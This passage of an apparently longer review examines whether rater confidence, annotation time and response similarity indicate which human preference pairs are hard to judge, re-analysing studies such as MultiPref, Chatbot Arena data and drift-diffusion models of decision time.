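Chang and colleagues at Uniphore, a company that sells AI systems for customer service, wanted pairs of agent transcripts in which the better one was known in advance, to test language models that grade agents. Each transcript records a whole session between an agent and a simulated customer of an airline, bank, shop or telephone company. The researchers chose one criterion (friendliness, clarity, or solving the customer's problem) and instructed an agent to do well on it in one session and less well in another. They labeled the session in which the agent was told to do well as the better one.

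To check these labels, six people at the company judged 150 pairs, three per pair. Each had to choose the session that was better on the criterion and say whether the choice was a guess, a leaning or certain. α was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three raters were certain and 0.270 on the other 109. Because the raters chose between two options, these values mean that two raters agreed on roughly 77% of pairs in the first group and 64% in the second.

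Chang and colleagues give a confidence interval only for all 150 pairs together, where α was 0.350 (0.24 to 0.45). Scaling that interval to the smaller groups gives a margin of error of about ±0.2 for the 41 pairs and ±0.12 for the 109. The difference between the groups is therefore probably real, but it could be much smaller than 0.275.

Part of the difference may also come from which panel judged which pairs. The raters worked in two panels of three, each with its own 75 pairs, and the first panel agreed more (α = 0.451) than the second (0.240). Two members of the second panel were both certain on only 16 pairs, so at most 16 of the 41 fully certain pairs came from that panel. At least 25 came from the first panel, which agreed more overall. Comparing within each panel is fairer. The table regroups the researchers' counts by taking the raters two at a time, so each pair of transcripts appears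 three times.

| | Agreement when both raters were certain | Agreement when at least one was not |
|---|---|---|
| First panel | 82 of 101 (81%) | 81 of 124 (65%) |
| Second panel | 55 of 75 (73%) | 86 of 150 (57%) |

The gap is about 16 points in both panels, so confidence went with agreement among these raters. When two raters were both certain, they still chose different sessions 39 times out of 176, or 22%. Some of these may be contested pairs on which the raters had different ideas of, say, friendliness. On others, one rater may have been certain and wrong. There were also only six raters, all software engineers or computer science researchers with experience of AI agents. People who know less about the task might judge their own certainty less well.

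The researchers then filtered the pairs with two language models. Each model chose the better session without seeing the label, and the researchers kept a pair only if both choices matched the label. Before filtering, the label matched the majority of the human raters on 73.3% of the 150 pairs. Afterwards, it matched on 84.6% of the remaining 104. The raters' average confidence, on a scale from 0 (a guess) to 2 (certain), rose only from 1.49 to 1.51. Chang and colleagues conclude that filtering did not simply leave the easy pairs.

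The first judge rejected 36 pairs, and the human majority contradicted the label on 22 of them. Yet raters were as confident about the rejected pairs as about the others, with an average of 1.49 in both groups. The filter therefore seems to have removed sessions that did not turn out as instructed, and raters do not seem to have found these especially hard to compare. With so few rejected pairs, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 or more, so it could have missed a modest effect.

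### Results from other kinds of annotation

Other annotation projects have asked people how confident they are, with mixed results. The clearest positive result is in *Emotion Ratings* (Troiano, Padó and Klinger, 2021). Three master's students marked each of 700 English sentences, from sources such as blogs, novels and film subtitles, as emotional or neutral. They also rated, from 1 to 3, their confidence for each sentence and the intensity of the emotion for those they marked emotional. Intensity is a rough counterpart of strength of preference.

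Agreement rose with confidence. Fleiss's κ, a version of κ for three or more raters, was 0.34 overall, but it was about 0 at the lowest level of confidence, 0.03 at the middle level and 0.39 at the highest. When one student called a sentence emotional and another did not, the first usually reported low confidence and a weak emotion. In one such group of 11 sentences, the student who saw an emotion never reported full confidence.

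Troiano and colleagues also tried to reduce disagreement by changing a student's "emotional" label to "neutral" whenever the student's reported confidence or intensity fell below a threshold. In preference data, this would be equivalent to counting slight preferences as ties. They report how many sentences received the same label from all three students after the change, and κ can be computed from these counts.

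| "Emotional" labels kept | Unanimous sentences, out of 700 | Unanimously emotional | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 392 | 304 | 0.34 |
| Confidence 2 or 3 | 359 | 187 | 0.35 |
| Confidence 3 only | 486 | 56 | 0.40 |
| Intensity 2 or 3 | 417 | 82 | 0.37 |
| Intensity 3 only | 626 | 7 | 0.30 |

The strictest intensity threshold raises the number of unanimous sentences from 392 to 626, but only because it turns nearly every sentence neutral. Chance-corrected agreement falls slightly. Keeping only fully confident labels raises κ by just 0.06, and the students then agree on an emotion in only 56 sentences.

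Intensity and confidence ratings were related but not interchangeable. On the 304 sentences that all three students had called emotional, the rank correlations between each student's two ratings were 0.50, 0.58 and 0.64. No student reported a very strong emotion with the lowest confidence, but some were sure of a weak one, so the combination of "slight" and "certain" from the egg example does occur. The reverse combination, strong but unsure, may be more likely in preference data than in emotion data, because a factual error can make one response much worse without the rater knowing which one contains it.

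An Estonian project found almost no link between confidence and agreement. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, had three people score 1,000 texts on a slider from 0 for fully objective to 100 for fully subjective. They also reported whether they were entirely certain, partially certain or not at all certain of each score. The researchers expected less certainty on texts with more disagreement. They added up the three certainty ratings for each text, and did the same for the differences between the three scores. The correlation between these totals was −0.09. It has the expected sign, but it would account for less than 1% of the variation in disagreement. (The reported p-value of 0.125 does not fit 1,000 texts, for which a correlation of this size would give about 0.004.)

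The weak result may be partly due to how the project measured disagreement. One annotator gave 391 texts a score of 0 and 234 a score of 100, together 62.5% of the dataset, while the other two used more of the slider. If two people score a text 75 and the third means the same thing but chooses 100, the differences between their scores add up to 50 even though all three agree. They would have no reason to report less certainty about such a text.

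The tasks also differed in what raters had to judge. The raters of agent transcripts applied written criteria and could look for definite failures, such as an agent never rebooking a flight. The Estonian annotators judged how subjective a text felt as a whole. People with different ideas of subjectivity can each be certain of their score, just as both raters of a contested pair can be. The emotion task was also personal, but most of its disputes seem to have been about borderline cases, where one student saw a faint emotion and another saw none. Confidence should drop more on borderline cases than in disputes between people with settled views.

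### Confident judgments and confident people

A third project, *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), asked 17 students whether film dialogues contained psychological manipulation. Three students judged each dialogue and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged each student's confidence and each student's rate of agreement with the others, and found a rank correlation of −0.21 (p = 0.41). This seems to contradict the emotion results, but the correlation compares students rather than individual dialogues. More confident students agreed with the others slightly less often, though with only 17 students the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.3.

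That correlation is computed across students, so it measures whether confident students are better at the task. To find hard items, we need to know whether each student agrees more with the others on the items that student feels sure about. The two answers can differ completely. Suppose that two raters judge equal numbers of easy and hard pairs.

| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
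| First rater's confidence | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Second rater's confidence | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| How often either rater matches the majority | 90% | 60% | 75% |

Each of the two raters is always more confident on easy pairs than on hard ones. One rater is much more confident than the other, but both match the majority 75% of the time, so the difference in their confidence doesn't reflect a difference in how often they match it. Pooling their judgments, as a researcher might with ordinary preference data, lowers the correlation between confidence and matching the majority from 0.35 for either rater alone to 0.15. This happens because the more confident rater reports more confidence on hard pairs than the other does on easy ones.

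Wang, Yang and colleagues explain their own result in a similar way, noting that some students habitually chose 4 or 5 while others chose 2 or 3 whenever they were not entirely sure. Troiano and colleagues avoided this problem when they related confidence to intensity by computing a separate correlation for each student. In the Estonian project, the same three people rated every text, so a habit of reporting high certainty would have raised every total by the same amount and could not have hidden a relationship. The uneven use of the 0–100 slider could have hidden one, because it affected only some texts.

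Reports of strength vary between people in the same way. The painting specialists also scored individual pictures from 1 to 5, and their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. The share of scores that were a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81% across specialists, even though Zhao and colleagues kept reference paintings for the levels of the scale on display during scoring. When the specialists compared pairs instead, one never used the tie option and another used it for 25.7% of judgments. Those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus, which the researchers take to mean that ties can hide real differences in quality.

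One person's use of a scale can also shift over time. Four months after the first round of the Estonian project, two of the annotators rescored 250 of the texts, most of them texts with large disagreements. The two annotators' new scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, but each annotator's new scores had a lower correlation with their own old ones, 0.58 for one and 0.42 for the other. One annotator told Gailit and colleagues that, after several subjective texts in a row, they may have begun looking for signs of objectivity. A rater who has just seen five pairs with large differences may likewise call the next difference slight.

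Researchers can correct for raters' steady habits by comparing each report with the same person's other reports. A "slightly better" would then count as a sign of difficulty from someone who nearly always says "much better", but not from someone who nearly always says "slightly better". This takes many judgments per person. MultiPref has about 200 per rater on average, which should be enough, while the memory study kept about nine per participant. The correction also assumes that everyone received a similar mix of pairs. If one rater was given mostly hard pairs, their low confidence would be accurate, and comparing it with their average would remove that sign of difficulty.

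## Does a longer annotation time mean a harder pair?

Software can log annotation time automatically, whereas stated strength and stated confidence each require an extra question, and raters use the answer scales differently. A longer time may indicate a closer pair, because in experiments on simple choices people usually decide faster when they have a stronger preference. But annotation time also includes the time raters spend reading the pair, which is often several hundred words long.

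### The drift-diffusion model

The expected link between time and difficulty comes from the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence. Suppose response A is better for a certain rater. The rater's evidence starts at 0 and on average moves towards A at a steady rate v, the drift, which is higher when the gap in utility is wider. Random noise of size s also pushes the evidence up and down, as when the rater notices a good point in A and then one in B. The rater stops and chooses A if the evidence reaches +a first, or B if it reaches −a first. The distance a, the barrier, represents caution, because a rater with a higher barrier waits for more evidence.

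The model gives one formula for accuracy and one for speed:

P(choosing the better response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av/s²))

Mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

The function tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 when x is large. If v is 0, the mean time is a²/s².

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry formula with a score gap of 2av/s², so the drift-diffusion model makes the same predictions about choices as Bradley–Terry, and it also predicts how long the choice takes. The second formula follows from the first. If P is the chance of choosing the better response, the evidence ends at +a with probability P and at −a otherwise, so its final value averages a(2P − 1). The evidence grows by v per unit of time on average, so the mean time is a(2P − 1)/v.

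The table gives the results of both formulas, with s = 1, for a quick rater (a = 1) and a careful one (a = 2). Times are in model units, each of which might be a few seconds.

| Drift v | Quick rater: chooses the better response | Quick rater: mean time | Careful rater: chooses the better response | Careful rater: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 | 69% | 3.80 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 98% | 1.93 |
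| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 99.97% | 1.00 |

The quick rater takes about twice as long on the hardest pair as on the easiest, as expected. But the careful rater takes as long on the easiest pair as the quick rater does on the hardest. A time of 1.00 can therefore come from a hard pair or a careful rater, so times are only comparable within one rater.

Individual decision times also vary widely around these means. For the quick rater, the standard deviation is 0.80 on the hardest pair, 0.58 on the middle one and 0.32 on the easiest. The mean times for the hardest and middle pairs differ by only 0.23, about a third of a standard deviation. Averaging many decisions by the same person on the same pair would remove this variation, but preference datasets rarely contain repeats.

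Time does even less to distinguish hard pairs from one another. If the drift falls from 0.2 to 0, meaning the two responses are exactly equal, the quick rater's mean time rises only from 0.99 to 1. Time distinguishes easy pairs from very easy ones better, since doubling the drift from 2 to 4 halves the mean time to 0.25, although accuracy can hardly rise any further.

In this version of the model, a slow answer is exactly as likely to be wrong as a fast answer by the same rater on the same pair. Slow answers are wrong more often across many pairs, because harder pairs take longer, but they may be wrong less often across many raters, because cautious people take longer.

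### Seconds of deciding, minutes of reading

The model covers only the decision, but a recorded time also includes everything else the rater does, which psychologists call non-decision time. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, note that studies of visual tasks often treat non-decision time as a constant, but in language tasks it may depend on the text.

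Preference pairs vary widely in length. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues recorded how people read 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The prompt and two responses together averaged 356 words, with a standard deviation of 225 and a range of 52 to 825, even after the researchers excluded the longest tenth of the data. At 200 words per minute, the average pair would take 107 seconds to read, with a standard deviation of 68 seconds.

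Suppose one unit of the model's time is five seconds. The quick rater then decides in 4.9 seconds on the hardest pair in the table and 2.4 seconds on the easiest. The difference of 2.5 seconds is about the time it takes to read eight words. Reading and deciding would take 50 seconds for a hard pair of 150 words and 182 seconds for an easy pair of 600 words, so judging difficulty by logged time would make the easy pair look much harder.

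Variation in length can hide most of the relationship between total time and difficulty across a dataset. Suppose half of the pairs have a drift of 0.2 and half have a drift of 2, lengths vary as in the 1,000 pairs, and length is unrelated to difficulty. The correlation between total time and difficulty would then be about 0.02. If one unit of time were 50 seconds, so that people spent most of a minute deciding on the hard pairs, the correlation would still be only about 0.17.

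Researchers could subtract the reading time if everyone read every word at a known speed, but people skim and skip. Even a 5% error in the assumed speed amounts to about five seconds on an average pair, which is twice the difference researchers are looking for in the first example.

### Where response times have helped

Two studies report that response times improve estimates of what people prefer. Both used the drift-diffusion model to generate the response times given to the learning method.

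The earlier study, *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), concerns a program that repeatedly shows a person two options and tries to find their favorite within a fixed amount of the person's time. The method counts a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1, then divides the average choice by the average decision time. By the formulas above, this ratio equals v/a. In the last row of the table, the quick rater's average choice is 0.96 and the average time is 0.48, which gives the correct value of 2.

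Choices alone reveal little about how strong a strong preference is. Someone who picks A 98% of the time and someone who picks it 99.97% of the time will give nearly identical answers to a handful of questions, but the second person decides in about half the time. Sawarni and colleagues derive formulas for the precision of estimates made with and without decision time, for a person whose barrier and non-decision time are known and who answers the same question many times.

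| Drift v (a = s = 1) | One answer with its time is worth this many answers without times |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 6.8 |

On a close pair, recording the annotation time adds about 3% to the information the answer gives about the size of the gap. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where times helped most with strong preferences and made little difference with weak ones. They wanted to find a person's favorite option, and measuring strong preferences accurately helps with that. It helps less with deciding which of several hard pairs is the hardest.

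Li and colleagues used three existing datasets of real choices and response times. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant, used the fit to simulate that person, and ran the program on the simulated person 300 times. In all three datasets, the program picked the wrong favorite less often when it used response times than when it used only choices. The real response times affected the results only through the fitted parameters, so the experiment tested whether the method works for people who behave as the model predicts.

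The program performed about as well when it received the total response time instead of the decision time alone. This is encouraging, but Li and colleagues assumed that each person's non-decision time was constant. A constant delay makes all preferences look weaker but doesn't change their order. If the quick rater has a delay of 1, the method estimates strengths of 0.43 for a drift of 1 and 0.65 for a drift of 2, which are in the right order. If the second pair has a longer text and a delay of 4, its estimate falls to 0.22, so the stronger preference looks like the weaker one.

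Sawarni and colleagues took real image pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 images that models generated from text descriptions, but simulated the choices and annotation times. They treated an existing image-scoring model's scores as the true utilities and used the drift-diffusion model to turn each difference in score into a choice and a time.

Their method learns the gap between two options from the choice Y (1 or −1), the decision time T and an estimate t of how long such a decision takes on average. The obvious approach is to look for the gap r that makes r × t match the average choice, by minimizing (Y − r × t)². Any error in t then goes straight into r. Sawarni and colleagues instead minimize

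(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

where r₀ is a rough first estimate of the gap from choices alone. Suppose that t is 10% too low and r₀ is 10% too high. With enough data, the obvious approach overestimates the gap by 11%, while the corrected one underestimates it by only 1%, because the extra term cancels most of the error. In the image experiment, the corrected method estimated the gaps more accurately than the obvious approach or a model trained only on choices.

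The correction also makes the method less sensitive to errors in the assumed non-decision time, which could help with text, but Sawarni and colleagues did not test it on text. They also assumed that everyone shares the same utilities. If real raters are distracted or decide in some other way, neither study would have detected it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is limited by unreliable times from crowdworkers, whose focus can vary.

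Differences in speed between people can also make a useful signal harmful. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this in simulation by training small reward models on 50 comparisons, with choices and times from the drift-diffusion model. To represent different raters, they divided the comparisons into five groups and multiplied each group's times by its own random factor. The slowest group typically took about ten times as long as the fastest, probably a wider spread than among real raters. They scored each model by the correlation between its predicted utility gaps and the true ones.

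| How the model used times | Raters differ in speed | Raters have the same speed |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Compared times within each group | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Compared times across all groups | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Comparing times within each group gave a small improvement in both cases. When the groups differed in speed, comparing times across them was much worse than ignoring times.

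### Time, length and agreement in MultiPref

MultiPref records how long real raters took to compare long responses. Kaufmann and colleagues used it to compare each pair's annotation time with its weighted agreement score, which is high when the four raters clearly prefer the same response. They treated this score as a stand-in for the true strength of preference, which is unknown. A negative correlation means that raters took longer on pairs they agreed on less, as the drift-diffusion model predicts.

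| Signals compared | Held constant | Rank correlation ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Time and length of the text | Rater | +0.47 |
| Time and agreement | Nothing | −0.05 |
| Time and agreement | Rater | −0.08 |
| Time and agreement | Rater and length | −0.05 |
| Length and agreement | Rater | −0.07 |

To control for differences between raters, Kaufmann and colleagues computed a correlation for each rater and took the median. To control for length as well, they sorted the pairs into eight groups by length and compared times only within each group.

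The correlations with agreement are all in the expected direction but tiny. If the signals followed a normal distribution, a correlation of −0.08 would mean that a pair in the slower half of a rater's judgments had a 53% chance of being in the half with less agreement, compared with 50% for a pair picked at random. Length predicts low agreement almost as well, at about 52%, and can be measured before anyone rates the pair.

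Greater length also tends to increase annotation time and lower agreement, so slow judgments would go with low agreement even if nobody hesitated over a choice. If length were the only link, the correlation between time and agreement would be about 0.47 × (−0.07) = −0.03. The observed correlation is −0.08, so length explains only part of it.

The partial correlation measures what is left of the link between two signals when a third is held constant. If time is t, agreement is g and length is l, the formula is

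ρ(t, g | l) = (ρ(t, g) − ρ(t, l) × ρ(l, g)) / √((1 − ρ(t, l)²)(1 − ρ(l, g)²))

The numerator is −0.08 − 0.47 × (−0.07) = −0.047 and the denominator is 0.88, so the partial correlation is about −0.053. This matches the −0.05 that Kaufmann and colleagues obtained by sorting pairs into length groups. It is only a rough check, because the three inputs are medians across raters. The median rater may differ from one correlation to another, so the medians do not have to satisfy the formula even if every individual rater's correlations do.

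Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that the weak time signal comes largely from length. By this calculation, length accounts for about two fifths of the signal (0.033 out of 0.08). The rest may reflect hesitation, but it is too small to help much in choosing individual pairs. Reward models trained on these times did no better than models trained on randomly ordered pairs.

Controlling for length more finely would not necessarily help, because it leaves fewer judgments to compare. When Kaufmann and colleagues used 32 length groups for each rater, 42% of the judgments had no other judgment to be compared with. The approach also assumes that people spend predictably more time on longer texts, but the researchers point out that raters may skim long ones.

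### Why is the link so weak?

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the MultiPref timer measured too much, because it also covered the extra questions about strength, separate qualities and reasons. Answering these could easily take longer than choosing, and the time probably varies with how much a rater likes to write and how many reasons there are to give.

However, the extra questions might strengthen the link between time and difficulty, because someone who finds two responses nearly equal may also take longer to compare their helpfulness and justify a choice. With only the total time for each judgment, we cannot tell whether the questions weaken or strengthen the link overall.

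The researchers propose looking at data collected with a simpler procedure, such as a forced choice with no further questions. A more direct test would keep the MultiPref questions and log when the rater first picks a response. If the extra questions explain the weak correlation with agreement, the time up to that first pick should have a clearly stronger correlation than −0.08. Randomly assigning half of the judgments to a form without the extra questions would also show whether expecting to justify a choice changes how people read.

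The agreement score may be part of the problem, because it describes four people, while the drift-diffusion model predicts how long one person takes from that person's own gap in utility. On a contested pair, agreement is low, but each rater may still decide quickly, which weakens the expected correlation. A fairer test would compare each person's time with the preference strength that person reported. MultiPref already contains both.

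Noise also weakens the observed correlation. One recorded time depends on interruptions and chance, and four votes give only a rough estimate of agreement. Suppose a third of the variation in times and half of the variation in agreement scores would recur if the researchers repeated the exercise. A correlation of −0.08 would then correspond to −0.08 / √(1/3 × 1/2) = −0.20 between noise-free versions of the two signals. That would be a real but modest relationship, though a dataset with one time per pair would still show only the weaker correlation.

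Other kinds of annotation don't always show even a weak link between time and agreement. The students who annotated Setswana tweets took about as long whether or not they agreed, and the tweets were too short for reading time to have hidden a link.

### How raters read

The total time spent on a pair doesn't show how the rater spent it. De Langis and colleagues tracked what raters were reading by blurring the prompt and both responses except for the words near the mouse pointer. They recruited 300 native English speakers through Prolific. Each rater judged 10 pairs, and each pair had three raters. Raters chose the more helpful response and then picked a reason from a short list.

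This design avoids two of the problems in MultiPref. It measures time as the average milliseconds per word a rater spent on the two responses, so a long text does not automatically count as slow. Raters answered the question about reasons after choosing, so it did not add to the reading time.

Agreement between the raters was low (α = 0.25). With two options, this means two raters of the same pair chose the same response roughly 62% of the time. De Langis and colleagues compared raters who agreed with each other to those who did not.

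| Average for raters who | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds per word | 315 | 338 |
| Path length (moves between the prompt and the responses) | 2.42 | 2.56 |
| Share of words read | 58% | 57% |

Raters who disagreed read about 7% more slowly (p = 0.006) and moved between the parts of the screen slightly more often (p = 0.001). The share of words that raters read did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that disagreement came from raters skipping more of the text.

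The difference in speed is in the direction the drift-diffusion model predicts, but it is small. The two responses in a pair averaged 272 words combined, so 23 milliseconds per word adds up to about 6 seconds. Differences in length between pairs affect annotation time far more, since an extra 225 words (one standard deviation) would take over a minute to read at these speeds. Each pair had three raters, which gives three comparisons between raters per pair, or about 3,000 in total. With that many comparisons, the reported t statistic of 2.73 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05 between reading speed and disagreement.

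This is about the same size as the correlation in MultiPref once rater and length are held constant. The two studies used different pairs, raters and interfaces, so the similarity may be partly a coincidence. Still, the timer here excluded the extra questions and the correlation was not strong, so those questions are a less convincing explanation for the weak correlation in MultiPref.

The p-values are probably too small, because the tests treated all the comparisons as independent even though each rater made ten judgments and each pair of responses appears in three comparisons. The researchers also pooled judgments from different raters, so the result may partly reflect slow readers disagreeing with others more often, rather than each person slowing down on hard pairs. Computing the difference separately for each rater would distinguish these explanations, but ten pairs per person would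 give very noisy estimates.

Data cleaning may also have removed some of the hesitation. De Langis and colleagues discarded stops of less than 160 milliseconds on a word, because the pointer was probably passing over it, and stops of more than four seconds, because the person was probably distracted. But someone who stops to think with the pointer at rest looks the same in the log as someone checking their phone. If the reported speeds come from the cleaned data, they reflect reading more than deliberation.

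The interface changes how people read. In a pilot study with 68 responses, 20 people commented on the mouse tracking, and seven of them disliked it because it slowed them down. The measured reading speeds are therefore probably lower than those of ordinary raters.

The pointer data also suggest that raters begin to decide before they finish reading. They skipped words mostly near the ends of responses, and they skipped more of the response they rejected (about 22 words on average) than of the one they chose (about 16), although the rejected responses were slightly shorter. If people stop reading a response once they know it is worse, they should spend less time reading easy pairs as well as less time thinking about them. Total time would then be a better signal of difficulty than the earlier calculation implies, because that calculation assumed people read every word before deciding. But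 the reduction in reading time seems small, since six words take about two seconds to read and raters who agreed did not read a noticeably smaller share of the text than those who disagreed.

Raters may re-read for different reasons. They returned to a part they had already left in 54% of judgments, most often to the response they eventually chose. Among those who re-read anything, 74% looked at the chosen response last, which suggests a final check. Raters who agreed with each other re-read more often, but those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses at least twice, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as indecision.

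Both habits take extra time, so total annotation time doesn't distinguish a rater who rechecks a choice from one who cannot choose. Each association is about as weak as the one for reading speed, and neither habit could identify hard pairs on its own. An interface that showed one response at a time and logged the order in which raters opened them could separate the two habits without blurring any text.

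## Are pairs of similar responses harder to judge?

Preference strength, confidence and annotation time are available only after someone has judged a pair. A program can measure similarity of wording or meaning beforehand, so developers could use it to decide which pairs need extra raters. But two similar responses may differ greatly in quality.

### Wording, meaning and quality

Programs measure similarity of wording by counting shared words or by computing the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. To measure similarity of meaning, researchers usually use embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that related texts get similar lists. They compare two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Two responses are similar in quality when people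 or a reward model give them close scores.

Suppose the prompt asks for a proof that consecutive square numbers differ by an odd number. One response reads "(n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1, which is odd," and the other reads "(n + 1)² − n² = 2n − 1, which is odd." They differ by one character, and their embeddings would probably be almost the same. But the second has the wrong sign (for n = 1, the difference is 4 − 1 = 3, not 1), so the gap in quality is large.

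A prompt might instead ask for a short poem about winter. One response is a rhyming verse about skaters on a canal, and the other is four unrhymed lines about a grandfather's coat. They share few words and describe different things, but readers might find them equally good. A reader with no preference has to call a tie or guess, whereas anyone can judge the proofs by trying n = 1. Ranking pairs by similarity of wording or meaning would still rate the proofs as harder to judge.

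Even measures of meaning only partly match people's judgments of similarity. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three people rate each of 90 pairs of responses to open-ended questions from 1 to 5 for overall similarity, then for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with judged similarity of meaning, compared with 0.61 for matching the responses sentence by sentence and 0.54 for BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. Embedding similarity had almost no relation to judged similarity of form (0.14, not significant), which depended more on whether both responses used lists and on their lengths. One pair with an embedding similarity of 0.85 was rated only 2 out of 5 for overall similarity.

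Embedding similarity also does little to distinguish one preference pair from another, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Qiu and colleagues collected responses from 18 models to 279 prompts. The average embedding similarity was 0.82 for two different models answering the same prompt, 0.90 for two responses from the same model, and about 0.1 for responses drawn at random across prompts. Most of the range therefore reflects differences in topic. The study did not collect judgments of which response was better, so it cannot show whether similar pairs are harder to judge.

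### Agreement and the quality gap

Most evidence that similar pairs are harder to judge concerns pairs that are similar in quality. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts and compared pairs of summaries themselves. They agreed with one another about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, between a model's summary and a person's, and about 65% of the time on the hardest, between two summaries sampled from the same model.

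If all pairs in each group had the same score gap, then under the Bradley–Terry model that gap would be about 2.1 for the easiest comparisons and 1.2 for the hardest. So even two samples from one model could differ enough for a typical rater to choose the higher-scoring one 77% of the time. The project's agreement figures exclude comparisons that either person marked as indifferent. These are probably the closest pairs, so excluding them may have made the hardest group look easier than it was.

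Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the same data to argue that agreement mostly reflects the difference in quality between the two responses. They give two examples, each judged by 22 raters. In the first, both summaries describe someone deciding whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip, and the vote split 11–11. In the second, both summaries concern a relationship with a married man, but one is garbled, and all 22 raters chose the other. Since the summaries in each pair cover the same topic, topic similarity would not have predicted which pair divided the raters.

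Gooding and Mansoor conclude that collecting only high-agreement pairs would select superficial comparisons. Raters easily agree that a summary is ungrammatical, but find it harder to compare tone or conciseness. To test whether this matters in training, the researchers trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 pairs each. They compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries using Kendall's rank correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1.

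| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| A range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The model trained on comparisons with a range of agreement was the most accurate at predicting held-out preferences, and it did best on coherence and relevance. The model trained on the comparisons with the lowest agreement was the least accurate, which is unsurprising because the "preferred" response in an 11–11 split is arbitrary.

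The advantage of training on a range of agreement levels, rather than on high agreement, is less certain. Gooding and Mansoor's random sample had nearly the same mix of agreement levels as the set they chose to cover a range, yet the models trained on the two sets scored 0.69 and 0.35 on factual consistency. If two similar training sets can produce a difference of 0.34, smaller differences in the table may also be due to chance. Work by Stiennon and colleagues from the same project gives some support for using a range. They found that including low-confidence labels improved their reward models, though less than high-confidence labels did.

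The argument about agreement is also circular. Gooding and Mansoor did not measure quality separately from the votes, so a pair on which raters agree counts as having a large quality gap by definition. The 2020 comparison avoids this problem because the researchers knew where each summary came from before anyone judged it.

### Six research systems, then three

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied reports from six deep-research systems, which search for sources and write long answers with citations. Five experts ranked reports from three systems at a time, taking 45 to 50 minutes per set, and two experts judged each set. The researchers converted the rankings into 600 comparisons. Agreement was low across all six systems, but it rose when they kept only systems whose overall rankings were far apart.

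| Systems compared | Agreement between two experts |
|---|---|
| All six | 55.0% |
| Three distinct systems (ranked first, third and last) | 64.1% |
| Two distinct systems (ranked first and last) | 73.1% |
| Three closest systems (ranked first, second and third) | 57.0% |
| Two closest systems (ranked first and second) | 55.3% |

These results only loosely fit the idea that a wider quality gap makes comparisons easier. Agreement was about the same for comparisons between the two closest systems as for comparisons among all six, although the full set includes easier comparisons and should have higher agreement. Sampling error may explain this. If each pair of systems appeared equally often, each pair had only about 40 comparisons, and its agreement figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The 18-point difference between the closest and most distinct pairs could then arise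 by chance about one time in eleven.

The rankings also came from the same experts' votes. If the experts happened to agree that one system was best and another worst, those systems would end up far apart in the ranking, and comparisons between them would show high agreement. Hwang and colleagues also note that the distinct systems differ in their goals and designs, so their reports may differ in more than quality.

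Ties lower all of these figures, because the researchers counted it as a disagreement when only one expert called a tie. They report that giving half credit in such cases would raise agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. Half credit could raise it to 77.5% at most, so 82.9% was probably calculated with full credit. If so, the experts chose opposite reports on only about 17% of comparisons, and much of the low agreement came from one expert seeing a difference where the other saw none.

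### Near-copies tie more often but split less

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) directly measured how similar responses were in wording and meaning. They used public data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models and vote for one or call a tie. For each pair of models, they computed the average similarity of the two models' responses.

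Voters called more ties for pairs of models whose responses had more similar wording, with a correlation of 0.36 to 0.43 depending on the data. They called a tie in 44% of comparisons between two versions of the same model, compared with 35% for unrelated models.

When voters did choose, however, they favored the better of two similar models more consistently than the Bradley–Terry model predicts. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 non-tied votes, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models. To measure this effect, Bakshi and colleagues multiplied the gap between two models' scores by a factor that depends on their similarity. The table gives the factor for each increase of one standard deviation in similarity.

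| Similarity of | 2024 data (481 model pairs) | 2025 data (981 model pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| Formatting and length | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| Meaning (opening of the response) | 1.03 | 1.07 |

These effects are small. A factor of 1.12 raises a predicted 70% win rate to 72%. For two versions of one model, the factor was 1.37 in the main analysis, which raises 70% to 76%. It fell to 1.21 when the researchers included all ties.

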